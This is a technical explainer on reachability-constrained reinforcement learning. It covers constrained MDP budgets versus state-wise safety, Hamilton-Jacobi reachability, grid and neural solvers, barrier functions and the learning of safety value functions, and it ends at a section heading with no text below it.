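# Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning: using reachable sets to keep an agent safe at every step

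## Safety at every step and safety on average

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot controller or a driving program, to earn as much reward as it can without ever entering a state that its designers have marked as a failure. It draws on reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, and on reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that identifies the states from which a system can still avoid failure. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) combine the two in a single training objective in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

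By then, researchers had been building safety limits into reinforcement learning for years, mostly by capping the average harm per episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Such a cap can still allow an agent to do what its designers wanted to rule out. How much it allows depends on the details of the cap, and for some harms it is better to limit the average.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

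An agent acts in time steps. At each step it observes a *state* $s$ (say, a car's position and speed), picks an *action* $a$ (how hard to brake), receives a number called the *reward*, $r(s,a)$, and arrives in a next state $s'$. The rule by which it picks actions is its *policy*, $\pi$. In the standard setting, which Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, lay out, the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards:

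$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The *value function* $V^{\pi}$ gives the expected reward from each state onward under the policy $\pi$. The dynamics are *deterministic* if the state and action fix the next state exactly, and *random* (or stochastic) if they fix only the probabilities of the next states, as when wind pushes a drone about.

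For any realistic system nobody can write down the value function, so a neural network called the *critic* learns to predict it. On average, the value of a state equals the reward at this step plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. After each step, the algorithm therefore compares the critic's prediction for $s$ with the reward received plus $\gamma$ times its prediction for $s'$, and adjusts the network to shrink the gap. A second network, the *actor*, holds the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates better than expected. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this method, called *actor-critic training*, makes the updates less noisy but introduces bias. They note the same of PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The bias matters more when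 the critic predicts danger instead of reward, because it then directly affects any claim of safety.

### A budget for harm, and a price that enforces it

Subtracting a penalty from the reward can discourage harm, but the right size of penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough and the fine stays fixed, reckless driving is profitable. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a designer can't work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The right size also varies by task. In a sweep of fixed penalty weights, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe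 In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalized return with weights up to 1 in a navigation task called DarkRoom and up to 30 for a simulated ant robot.

The standard alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It keeps a separate cost $c(s,a)$ for harm and sets a budget $d$ for its expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

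In OpenAI's example, the designer now picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The adjustable fine is a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$. Write $J_r$ for the expected total reward and $J_c$ for the expected total cost. The constrained problem then becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is the same problem by holding the policy fixed and varying only $\lambda$. If the policy is over budget, the minimizing $\lambda$ goes to infinity and the policy's score goes to minus infinity. If it is under budget, the minimizing $\lambda$ is zero and only the reward remains. The maximization therefore never selects a policy that breaks the budget.

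In practice nobody sends $\lambda$ to infinity. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current price and updating the price by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With a budget of 25, a step size of 0.01 and an agent that averages 40 units of cost, each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.15. Once the agent is down to 20 units, each update lowers it by 0.05.

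This update responds to the accumulated excess of cost over the budget, which makes it an integral controller in control engineering terms. Its best-known defect is that the cost overshoots the budget and then oscillates around it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute this to the integral control, and they damp the oscillations by also reacting to the current error and its rate of change. The problem persists, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the same multiplier.

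### What the budget lets through

State-wise safety drops the sum. Let $h(s)$ be a number that is at or below 0 when a state is allowed and above 0 when the state is a failure. The requirement is

$$h(s_t)\le 0\quad\text{for every } t$$

If a car must keep at least two metres from the vehicle in front, $h$ could be two minus the gap in metres. A car that keeps a gap of ten metres for 999 steps and touches the vehicle in front on one other step has an average gap of 9.99 metres. Yu and colleagues object to expected costs because they spread the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory.

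The budgets used in practice are loose enough for the difference between average and state-wise safety to matter. In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues gave every unsafe step a cost of 1, ran episodes of 1,000 steps and set $d=25$, which allows an average of 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. This limit permits two agents that state-wise safety rules out. One takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode. The other is safe throughout 99 episodes out of 100 and unsafe at every step of the hundredth, for an average cost of 10 per episode.

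A limit on the *probability of failure* distinguishes the two agents. Mestres and colleagues require the agent to stay in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta=0.01$, the erratic agent meets this constraint because it fails in exactly one episode in a hundred, while the agent with 25 unsafe steps per episode violates it because it fails in every episode. Setting $\delta=0$ gives state-wise safety up to the end of the episode.

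A small enough budget for the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of any unsafe step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that this probability is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%, while a budget of 25 guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. A low failure probability does not guarantee that an agent stays within the budget. For example, an agent that takes ten unsafe steps in one episode out of 200, and none in the others, has a failure probability of 0.5% but an expected count of 0.05, five times the budget of 0.01.

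All of this assumes an undiscounted sum, as in the Safety Gym experiments. Many CMDP formulations discount the cost as they discount the reward, and the guarantee then no longer holds. At $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts for only $0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066$ of a crash now. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and the designer sets the budget to $d=0.01$, intending to allow at most one crash per hundred episodes. An agent that crashes in every episode is still within budget if each crash happens at step 459 or later.

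Setting the budget to zero would enforce safety at every step in theory, but it causes problems in training. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means zero cost at every step with probability one, with or without discounting. But with $d=0$ the multiplier can never decrease, because $J_c-0$ is never negative. If even a few episodes start in a hopeless position, such as a car at full speed one metre from a wall, no policy brings $J_c$ to zero. The multiplier then grows without limit, and because the same multiplier applies to all states, it eventually outweighs the reward even where safety was never in doubt. A cost of 0 or 1 also gives no warning, since it stays at 0 until the step of the failure. Reachability methods avoid these difficulties by using $h$ directly and requiring safety only in states where some policy can maintain it, known as the largest feasible set.

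Some methods with per-step limits still enforce them only on average. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a problem with a cost limit at every transition. They observe that any policy that meets this limit also meets a suitably chosen total budget, but that a policy can meet the total budget and still break the per-step limit. Their algorithm, however, bounds the *expected* value of the worst cost in an episode, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. They also state that no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

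### Where averages are the better choice

The first argument for budgets is that noise can make it impossible to guarantee safety at every step. Suppose random disturbances give even the best policy an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failing at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it fails in about 9.5% of episodes. No policy meets the state-wise requirement with certainty, so the requirement rules out every policy and gives a designer no way to rank them. The designer can still rank policies by their expected number of unsafe steps, which is 0.1 per episode for the best one.

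Averages are also much easier to optimize. Expected cost is additive, like expected reward, so when the two share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal $r-\lambda c$ is the reward value minus $\lambda$ times the cost value. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason why the formulation is popular. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm needs only a second critic for cost and a rule for setting $\lambda$. The worst $h$ along a trajectory is a maximum rather than a sum, so its critic needs a different equation.

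Some harms accumulate over many steps. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. No single step of energy use is a failure, but the total can be. Wear on a machine and a patient's radiation dose accumulate in the same way.

Wachi and colleagues note that formulations requiring safety with probability one usually lead to lower reward. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) notes more specifically that methods that confine the policy to an *estimated* safe set are often overly conservative, with low costs and low rewards. This criticism applies more to the estimate than to the goal of staying safe at every step, but anyone who uses these methods has to work with an estimate.

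The noise argument seems the strongest of these, and it supports a limit on the probability of failure at least as well as it supports a budget of 25. The argument from accumulating harm is sound for the harms it describes, but a collision is not one of them.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Defenders of the state-wise view have a reply to the electric car. Treat the remaining charge as part of the state, and "never run out" becomes a constraint on every step. Sootla and colleagues do this for any non-negative cost. They add a variable $z$ to the state, start it at the full budget, and update it as the agent spends:

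$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. Without discounting ($\gamma_c=1$) this is plain subtraction. With discounting, the division re-expresses what is left in the current step's units, so that the same update rule holds at every step. Because costs are never negative, an agent that has overspent can never get back above zero. The total therefore stays within budget exactly when $z_t\ge 0$ at every step, which in the notation used here is the state constraint $h(s,z)=-z\le 0$. Yu and colleagues make the same move to argue that reachability constraints cover budgets too.

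The policy can now take into account how much of the safety budget has been used. A robot with 20 units left may cut across a hazard, but with none left it must go around from the same position. A standard CMDP policy depends only on $s$ and has to act identically in both cases, which Sootla and colleagues regard as a limitation of the usual formulation.

However, the rewritten constraint is stricter than the original because it applies the budget to *every* episode, while the CMDP limits only the average. The erratic agent from before, which has one disastrous episode in a hundred, satisfies an expected budget of 25 but violates the rewritten constraint.

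Wachi and colleagues prove a version for expected budgets, in which the expected cost at each step must not exceed the expected remaining budget. The expected remaining budget depends on the policy's average spending across all episodes, so the constraint can't be checked from a single state. Adding the remaining budget to the state therefore works for budgets that must hold every time, such as a battery, though each budget adds a state dimension. It doesn't work for budgets that only need to hold on average, because whether they hold still isn't a property of individual states.

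### What Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium measure

Most experiments in this literature use two simulated benchmarks, both of which score agents by averages. One is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. In each environment, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through clutter. The robot is Point, which turns and moves in the plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. The clutter includes hazards (circles on the ground that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode. Eighteen environments have safety constraints and nine do not.

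Ray and colleagues track the average return per episode, the average total cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training. The last measure includes the harm an agent does while it is still learning. In their baseline runs across the eighteen constrained environments, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 24% of unconstrained PPO's return, and its cost above the budget was under 3% of unconstrained PPO's. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, earned 78% of unconstrained PPO's return, and its cost above the budget was 59% of unconstrained PPO's.

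Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, adds robots, speed limits for running robots, camera-only input and tasks for several agents. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. They report reward relative to unconstrained PPO and cost relative to a limit, again 25, and count an algorithm as compliant if its average cost is at or under that limit. In the easier of the constrained Point Goal tasks, the compliant single-agent algorithm with the highest reward had an average cost of 0.91 times the limit. If each unsafe step adds one point, that is about 23 unsafe steps per episode on average. The score would be the same whether the robot spent 23 steps inside a hazard in every episode or 230 steps in every tenth episode and none in the others.

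## Reachable sets and the largest feasible set

To require safety only where it is possible, a method must identify the states from which the agent can stay safe. Control theorists have studied this problem for decades, and their definitions carry over to reinforcement learning almost unchanged.

### Allowed, feasible and doomed states

The condition for an allowed state, $h(s)\le 0$, describes the present moment only. Yu and colleagues define two smaller sets that take the future into account. The *feasible set* of a policy $\pi$ contains the states from which that policy never enters the failure set:

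$$S_f^{\pi}=\{\,s:\ h(s_t)\le 0 \text{ for every } t,\ \text{starting at } s_0=s \text{ and following } \pi\,\}$$

The *largest feasible set*, $S_f$, contains the states from which at least one policy achieves this. A trajectory includes its own first state, so every feasible state is allowed, and the sets nest:

$$S_f^{\pi}\;\subseteq\; S_f\;\subseteq\;\{\,s:\ h(s)\le 0\,\}$$

The states outside $S_f$ form the *backward reachable set*, which consists of the failure set plus the allowed states from which every course of action ends in failure. In the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) use "set" only for the states that lead to failure at exactly a given time, and "tube" for those that lead to failure at any moment up to that time. Safety means avoiding failure at every moment, so "backward reachable set" here means the tube with no time limit.

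A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. A policy's feasible set always has this property. If the policy never fails from $s$, it never fails from the next state either, because the trajectory from there is the rest of the trajectory from $s$. Conversely, any forward invariant set that contains only allowed states lies inside $S_f$, so a designer can certify safety for all time by finding such a set and checking that the policy keeps the system inside it. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the complement of the backward reachable set as the largest safe set in which a controller can keep the system.

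The *forward reachable set* contains all states the system could be in at a later time, given its present state, its inputs and the possible disturbances.

### Two boundaries worked out by hand

A car travelling at $v=20$ m/s that can brake at up to $b=8$ m/s² needs $v^2/(2b)=400/16=25$ metres to stop. At 20 metres from a wall, its state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash, since even under full braking it reaches the wall at about 9 m/s. The largest feasible set contains the states in which the gap to the wall is at least $v^2/16$. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed, so at 30 metres the car is inside the largest feasible set but outside that policy's feasible set.

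The forward reachable set from those 30 metres includes failures even though the car can still stop. After two seconds, the gap could be anything from 6 metres (full braking) to minus 10 (no braking, if the model lets the car pass through the wall). A forward set that covers every possible action therefore shows whether failure is possible, while the backward set shows whether it is unavoidable. When the plan is fixed and only the disturbances vary, a forward set can certify that the plan is safe, which is how methods based on zonotopes and similar enclosures use it.

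The standard test problem in this field is the *double integrator*, a mass that an agent pushes along a line. Its state is its position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, with $\dot x_1=x_2$ and $\dot x_2=a$, where $a$ is the acceleration. Yu and colleagues limit $a$ to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and require position and velocity to stay between $-5$ and $5$.

Suppose the mass is moving right, so $x_2\ge 0$. The best it can do to avoid the right-hand limit is to brake at $a=-0.5$. It then covers a distance of $x_2^2/(2\cdot 0.5)=x_2^2$ before it stops, which takes it as far as $x_1+x_2^2$. Once at rest it can stay there with $a=0$. The boundary of the largest feasible set is therefore

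$$x_1+x_2^2=5\qquad (x_2\ge 0)$$

and, by symmetry, $x_1-x_2^2=-5$ for a mass moving left. The highest feasible speed is $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$, at the far end of the track, so the velocity limit of 5 never comes into play. The region between the two curves has an area of about 42, against 100 for the square of allowed states. In this very simple system, 58% of the allowed states are already doomed.

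### An equation for the worst future value

A derivation like this is possible for few systems. The general approach is to compute the *safety value function* $V(s)$, the largest value that $h$ takes along the trajectory from $s$ if the agent acts as safely as it can. For the car, with $h$ equal to minus the gap, $V=v^2/16-\text{gap}$. This is $+5$ at 20 metres from the wall, where the car needs 5 more metres to stop, and $-5$ at 30 metres. The largest feasible set contains exactly the states with $V(s)\le 0$.

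Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds $V$ by working backwards from a time horizon $T$. Let the system follow $\dot s=f(s,a,d)$, where $d$ is a disturbance such as wind. The agent picks actions to keep the worst $h$ low and the disturbance does whatever raises it most. Ganai and colleagues give the resulting equation, the *Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality*:

$$\max\Big\{\,h(s)-V(s,t),\;\;\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_{a}\max_{d}\,\nabla_s V\cdot f(s,a,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(s,T)=h(s)$$

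The larger of the two terms is always zero, so neither can be positive. For the first term, this means that the worst future value is at least as bad as the present one. The second term is the rate at which $V$ changes along the trajectory when the agent acts as well as possible against the worst disturbance. If the worst moment lies ahead, $V$ exceeds $h$, so the second term must be zero and $V$ stays constant until then. If the worst moment is now, $V$ equals $h$ and can fall afterwards. At the horizon, no future remains, so $V$ equals $h$.

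The double integrator confirms this. With only the right-hand limit, $h=x_1-5$, and for a mass moving right, $V=x_1+x_2^2-5$. The gradient of $V$ is $(1,\,2x_2)$ and the dynamics are $(x_2,\,a)$, so their dot product is $x_2(1+2a)$. Full braking, $a=-0.5$, minimizes this product and makes it zero. For a mass moving left, $V=h$ and the dot product is $x_2$, which is negative.

The gradient in the equation doesn't exist where $V$ has a crease, for instance where the nearest danger switches from one wall to the other. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution, the *viscosity solution*, which singles out the true value function. Much of the control literature uses the opposite sign, so failure lies at or below zero and the maxima and minima change places. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026)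 counts avoiding failure as one of five standard tasks, which also include reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, and shows that a single equation of this type covers all five.

### Solving it on a grid

The classical solvers store $V$ at the points of a grid laid over the state space. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) set out the algorithm in *OptimizedDP*, and other toolboxes, such as the one that Molu (2025) presents in *LevelSetPy*, use the same ingredients:

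1. Set $V=h$ at every grid point. This is the value at the horizon.
2. Estimate the gradient of $V$ at each point from the differences between neighbouring points.
3. Find the action that minimizes $\nabla V\cdot f$ and the disturbance that maximizes it. For the double integrator this means $a=-0.5$ wherever $V$ increases with velocity and $a=+0.5$ wherever it decreases.
4. Add a little artificial smoothing, which keeps the scheme stable around creases, and take a small step back in time. The step has to be short enough that information crosses less than one grid cell.
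5. Keep the larger of the old and new values at each point, so that a doomed state stays doomed. Repeat until the horizon is long enough or $V$ stops changing.

Given a fine enough grid, this is the most trustworthy way to find the largest feasible set of a general nonlinear system, and it serves as ground truth for other methods. Its weakness is that memory use and computing time grow rapidly with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per axis, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 grid points and a six-dimensional one needs $10^{12}$, which take up about 4 terabytes in single precision. On a 16-thread desktop processor, Bui and colleagues solved a three-dimensional problem with 100 points per axis in 0.56 seconds. Their six-dimensional problem took 24 hours with only 25 points per axis, and they consider six dimensions the limit for a computer with 32 GB of memory. Ganai and colleagues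 likewise found no practical use beyond six dimensions in their 2024 survey, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still puts the limit at five or six.

Coarsening the grid saves computation time but can make the resulting controller unsafe. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a value function for a six-dimensional vehicle model that took over 115 hours to compute even on a reduced grid. The controller that used it crashed before finishing three laps because interpolation between the widely spaced grid points was too imprecise.

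Recent work has made the computation faster. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) run the classical scheme on a single workstation graphics card. They solve a three-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per axis in 9 milliseconds, and their set differs from a reference solver's in four of about 11,200 cells. A robot can therefore recompute its feasible set many times a second as the wind or the obstacles change, whereas earlier systems looked it up in a table computed hours before. In four dimensions, the computation takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. Weekly and Bayen say that computation still grows exponentially with dimension and that other methods are more suitable above four dimensions.

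### Ways round the grid

The least computationally demanding way to avoid a grid over the full state space is to split the system into parts. For a drone in a rectangular room with separate thrusters for its two horizontal axes, each axis is a double integrator. The drone is safe exactly when both axes are, so its value is the larger of the two separate values. Two grids of 10,000 points replace one of 100 million. This split no longer works if there is a pillar in the middle of the room. The drone hits the pillar only if both coordinates are within the pillar's range at the same moment, and the worst moments on the two axes need not coincide. The split also fails if total thrust is limited, since hard braking on one axis leaves less thrust for the other.

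*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) develops a more general version, which Bansal and colleagues describe as exact for a class of systems whose parts may share states, controls and disturbances. The method handles a six-dimensional model of an acrobatic quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover. If a system can't be split exactly, the designer can drop a variable from a subsystem and treat it as a disturbance that takes its worst possible value. The resulting safe set leaves out some safe states but includes no unsafe ones.

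Splitting a problem carelessly makes some unsafe states look safe. Bansal and Tomlin (2020) give an example in *DeepReach* with one pursuing vehicle and two evaders. Engineers usually analyse each pair of vehicles separately, then take the union of the states from which a collision is unavoidable. But an evader escaping the pursuer can run into the other evader, so the union misses some states that are unsafe when all three vehicles are considered together.

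For linear dynamics, the *Hopf formula* removes the need for a grid. It computes the value at a chosen state and time by optimizing over a single vector with as many entries as the state. Bansal and colleagues note that this makes real-time evaluation possible, though each query gives the value at one point, not the whole boundary. Weekly and Bayen cite newer work that extends the formula to nonlinear systems by bounding the error of a linear approximation and treating that error as a worst-case disturbance, which again makes the safe set smaller.

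*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin) solves the general nonlinear problem approximately, using a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs $V$. Each training step samples 65,000 random states and penalizes the network by how much it violates the variational inequality, so training needs no precomputed values of $V$. A second penalty applies to differences from $h$ at the horizon, because otherwise the network could satisfy the inequality with a useless solution such as a constant. Training starts at the horizon and gradually extends to earlier times, as a grid solver does. The network uses sine functions as its nonlinearity because the inequality involves gradients, which the more common ReLU networks represent poorly because they are piecewise linear.

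After 16 hours of training on a three-dimensional pursuit problem with a known solution, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. The nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles took 20 hours, and a ten-dimensional driving problem took 25. On a grid with 100 points per axis, going from three dimensions to nine would have multiplied the computation by $10^{12}$. Bansal and Tomlin attribute the small increase in training time to simple structure in the value functions of common robots, and they don't expect every system to scale this well. Their method needs a known model of the dynamics, since $f$ appears in the loss. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* that most of its successors also assume that the best action and worst disturbance in step 3 are quick to compute.

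A low training loss doesn't guarantee a correct value function. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) tried DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down, with two state variables and one parameter. It converged to a physically impossible solution in which far too many states counted as safe. To fix this, they simulate many random action sequences from sampled states, record the best outcome for each state, and train the network to fit both these outcomes and the equation. They measure success by the share of the state space that passes a statistical safety check after training, at a 99.9% safety rate. For a 13-dimensional quadrotor, this share rose from 71% to 94%. The maximum is about 97%, because the obstacle takes up the rest. For a seven-dimensional model racing car, it rose from zero to 76%. Training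 took five hours for the car but 2.8 hours for a 40-dimensional system of communicating nodes, so the difficulty of the dynamics mattered more than the number of dimensions.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Contract2Reach* that methods of the DeepReach type are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They instead train a separate network for each time slice, working backwards, with targets taken from simulated steps and the slice already learned. Their results on the 13- and 40-dimensional systems are competitive with the earlier solvers, and in their tests the boundary of the set depends less on the learning rate. They also found that measures of total volume had missed errors at the boundary, which matter because that is where an agent has to act.

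In the most direct test, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) simulated a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state flying among spheres. DeepReach, trained afresh for each scene, identified almost every safe state, but between 0.10% and 13.2% of its flights collided, depending on the setting. The paper's own, more conservative method reduced the collision rate to between 0.004% and 0.16%, but it recovered only 79% of the reference safe set in the densest scenes. No grid solution exists for a system with this many dimensions, so there is no exact record of which states were truly safe.

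### Barrier functions and safety indices

A designer who doesn't need the largest feasible set can look for any forward invariant set of allowed states. A *control barrier function* $B(s)$ describes such a set. It is above 0 at every failure state, and from any state with $B(s)\le 0$, some available action keeps $B$ at or below 0. An agent that starts in a state with $B(s)\le 0$ can therefore avoid failure forever. The function certifies nothing about the other states, which may be doomed or may be left out only because the designer chose a poor function. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function is a control barrier function once it stops changing with the horizon, and it gives the largest possible set. A designer can write down and check other barrier functions without solving the equation over the whole state space, but Bansal and Tomlin caution that finding a valid one is hard when control or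 disturbances are bounded.

A common choice, which Yu and colleagues use as a baseline, builds the barrier from $h$ and its rate of change:

$$B(s)=\dot h(s)+\mu\,h(s)\le 0$$

with $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The system may use up its safety margin only in proportion to the margin that remains. For the double integrator at a distance $D$ from the right-hand limit, the condition becomes $x_2\le \mu D$. The true limit, from the boundary derived above, is $x_2\le\sqrt{D}$.

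With $\mu=0.2$ the barrier is valid, since following it never requires braking of more than 0.4, and 0.5 is available. But at a distance of 1 it allows a speed of only 0.2, where 1 would be safe, and over both directions of travel it covers only 47% of the largest feasible set. If $\mu$ is too large, the barrier allows speeds that are unsafe. At $\mu=0.5$ and a distance of 9, it allows a speed of 4.5, but the agent can't stop in time at any speed above 3. The largest $\mu$ that works across the whole track is about 0.22, which raises the coverage to 53%. No choice of $\mu$ gives the full set, because the barrier's boundary is a straight line and the true boundary is a parabola.

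A *safety index* has more parameters to adjust. Yu and colleagues write it as

$$\varphi(s)=\sigma-(-h(s))^{n}+k\,\dot h(s)$$

and require $\varphi(s')\le\max\{\varphi(s)-\eta,\,0\}$. An index at or below 0 must stay there, and a positive one must fall by at least $\eta$ per step until it reaches 0. For the double integrator, setting $n=\tfrac12$, $k=1$ and $\sigma=0$ gives $\varphi\le 0$ exactly when $x_2\le\sqrt{D}$, which is the true boundary. A designer can only pick these values by already knowing how the system brakes. For a quadrotor that tilts as it climbs, nobody knows the right shape in advance, and a cautious guess gives up part of the set.

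Yu and colleagues show the drawbacks of this with a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, which they trained to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With the barrier constraint, the quadrotor never broke the altitude limits but mostly flew sideways, because the learned barrier classed as unsafe every state they plotted in which the quadrotor was moving up or down at 1 m/s. With the safety index, whose parameters they also chose by hand, it flew above the upper limit.

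Learning the barrier from data avoids having to guess its shape but doesn't reliably enlarge the safe set. For the vertical drone at its highest thrust setting, Feng and colleagues report that a neural barrier function marked 31% of the state space as safe, compared with 57% for their reachability solver after the statistical check. On the racing car, the neural barrier's "safe" set overlapped heavily with the failure set.

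## The safety value function and how it is learned

Grid solvers need a model of the dynamics and a state with at most five or six dimensions, and most systems trained with reinforcement learning have neither. An agent can instead learn the safety value from experience, much as it learns the value of reward. But the safety value is a maximum rather than a sum, and the usual learning rule doesn't reliably converge on a maximum.

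### The worst value still to come

The safety value $V(s)$ assumes that the agent acts as safely as it can. Every policy $\pi$ also has a safety value of its own. Yu and colleagues write it as $V_h^{\pi}$, which keeps it apart from the reward value $V^{\pi}$:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\max_{t\ge 0}\,h(s_t)\ \text{ when following }\pi,\qquad V(s)=\min_{\pi}V_h^{\pi}(s)$$

The policy's feasible set contains exactly the states with $V_h^{\pi}(s)\le 0$.

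Both values obey a *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of a state to the value of the next one. The worst value from now on is either the present one or the worst one from the next state onward, whichever is larger:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\max\{\,h(s),\;V_h^{\pi}(s')\,\}$$

An agent that wants to be as safe as possible also chooses its action. It can't change $h(s)$ any more, so it heads for the next state with the lowest value:

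$$V(s)=\max\{\,h(s),\;\min_{a}V(s')\,\}$$

*Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) brought the second equation into reinforcement learning, and Yu and colleagues extended it to arbitrary policies. The extension matters because a policy that solves the second equation only avoids danger. Yu and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should catch objects quickly. The arm needs the safest possible action only at the boundary of the feasible set, and in the interior it can prioritize speed. The fixed-policy equation gives the safety value of the arm's policy.

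Neither equation requires a model. An algorithm can take a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, compute the target $y=\max\{h(s),V(s')\}$ from its current estimate, and move the estimate part of the way there:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\big(y-V(s)\big)$$

This is *temporal-difference learning*, the method that trains ordinary critics, with a maximum in place of a sum.

### Why the updates can settle on a wrong answer

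Suppose a car is at rest 10 metres from a wall, and $h$ is minus the distance to the wall. If the policy leaves the car parked, the next state is the same as the current one, and the Bellman equation becomes $V=\max\{-10,\,V\}$. The true value is $-10$, but every number above $-10$ also satisfies the equation. If a newly initialized network outputs $+3$ for this state, which wrongly marks it as unsafe, the update leaves the value at $+3$. Later updates then spread the error to every state from which the policy brings the car to rest there.

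Ordinary value learning doesn't have this problem because its update is a *contraction*. Let $T$ stand for one round of updates at every state, and let $\lVert V_1-V_2\rVert$ be the largest difference between two estimates at any state. The update is a contraction if, for some $\kappa<1$ and any two estimates,

$$\lVert TV_1-TV_2\rVert\le\kappa\,\lVert V_1-V_2\rVert$$

In that case exactly one estimate satisfies the Bellman equation, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point, because each update multiplies the error by at most $\kappa$. For discounted reward, $\kappa=\gamma$. The safety update has no such factor. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) show this with constant estimates in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. If $C$ is larger than every value of $h$, then $\max\{h(s),C\}=C$ at every state, so the update leaves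 the estimate $V=C$ unchanged.

The errors that persist all lie on one side. Starting from an estimate $V_0$ and following a fixed policy, $k$ rounds of updates give

$$V_k(s)=\max\{\,h(s_0),\,\dots,\,h(s_{k-1}),\,V_0(s_k)\,\}$$

The update replaces a starting value that is too low once it reaches a larger $h$, but it may never correct one that is too high. Grid solvers avoid this problem by starting from $V=h$. A neural network can also start low, but each training step that corrects its value at one state slightly changes its values at others. If this accidentally creates an overestimate at a state like the parked car's, the update cannot remove it.

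Akametalu and colleagues had a second reason to want a contraction. It converges from any starting point, so an engineer can save computation by starting from the solution for a similar system, or use faster solution methods that the plain equation doesn't support.

### A discount that restores convergence

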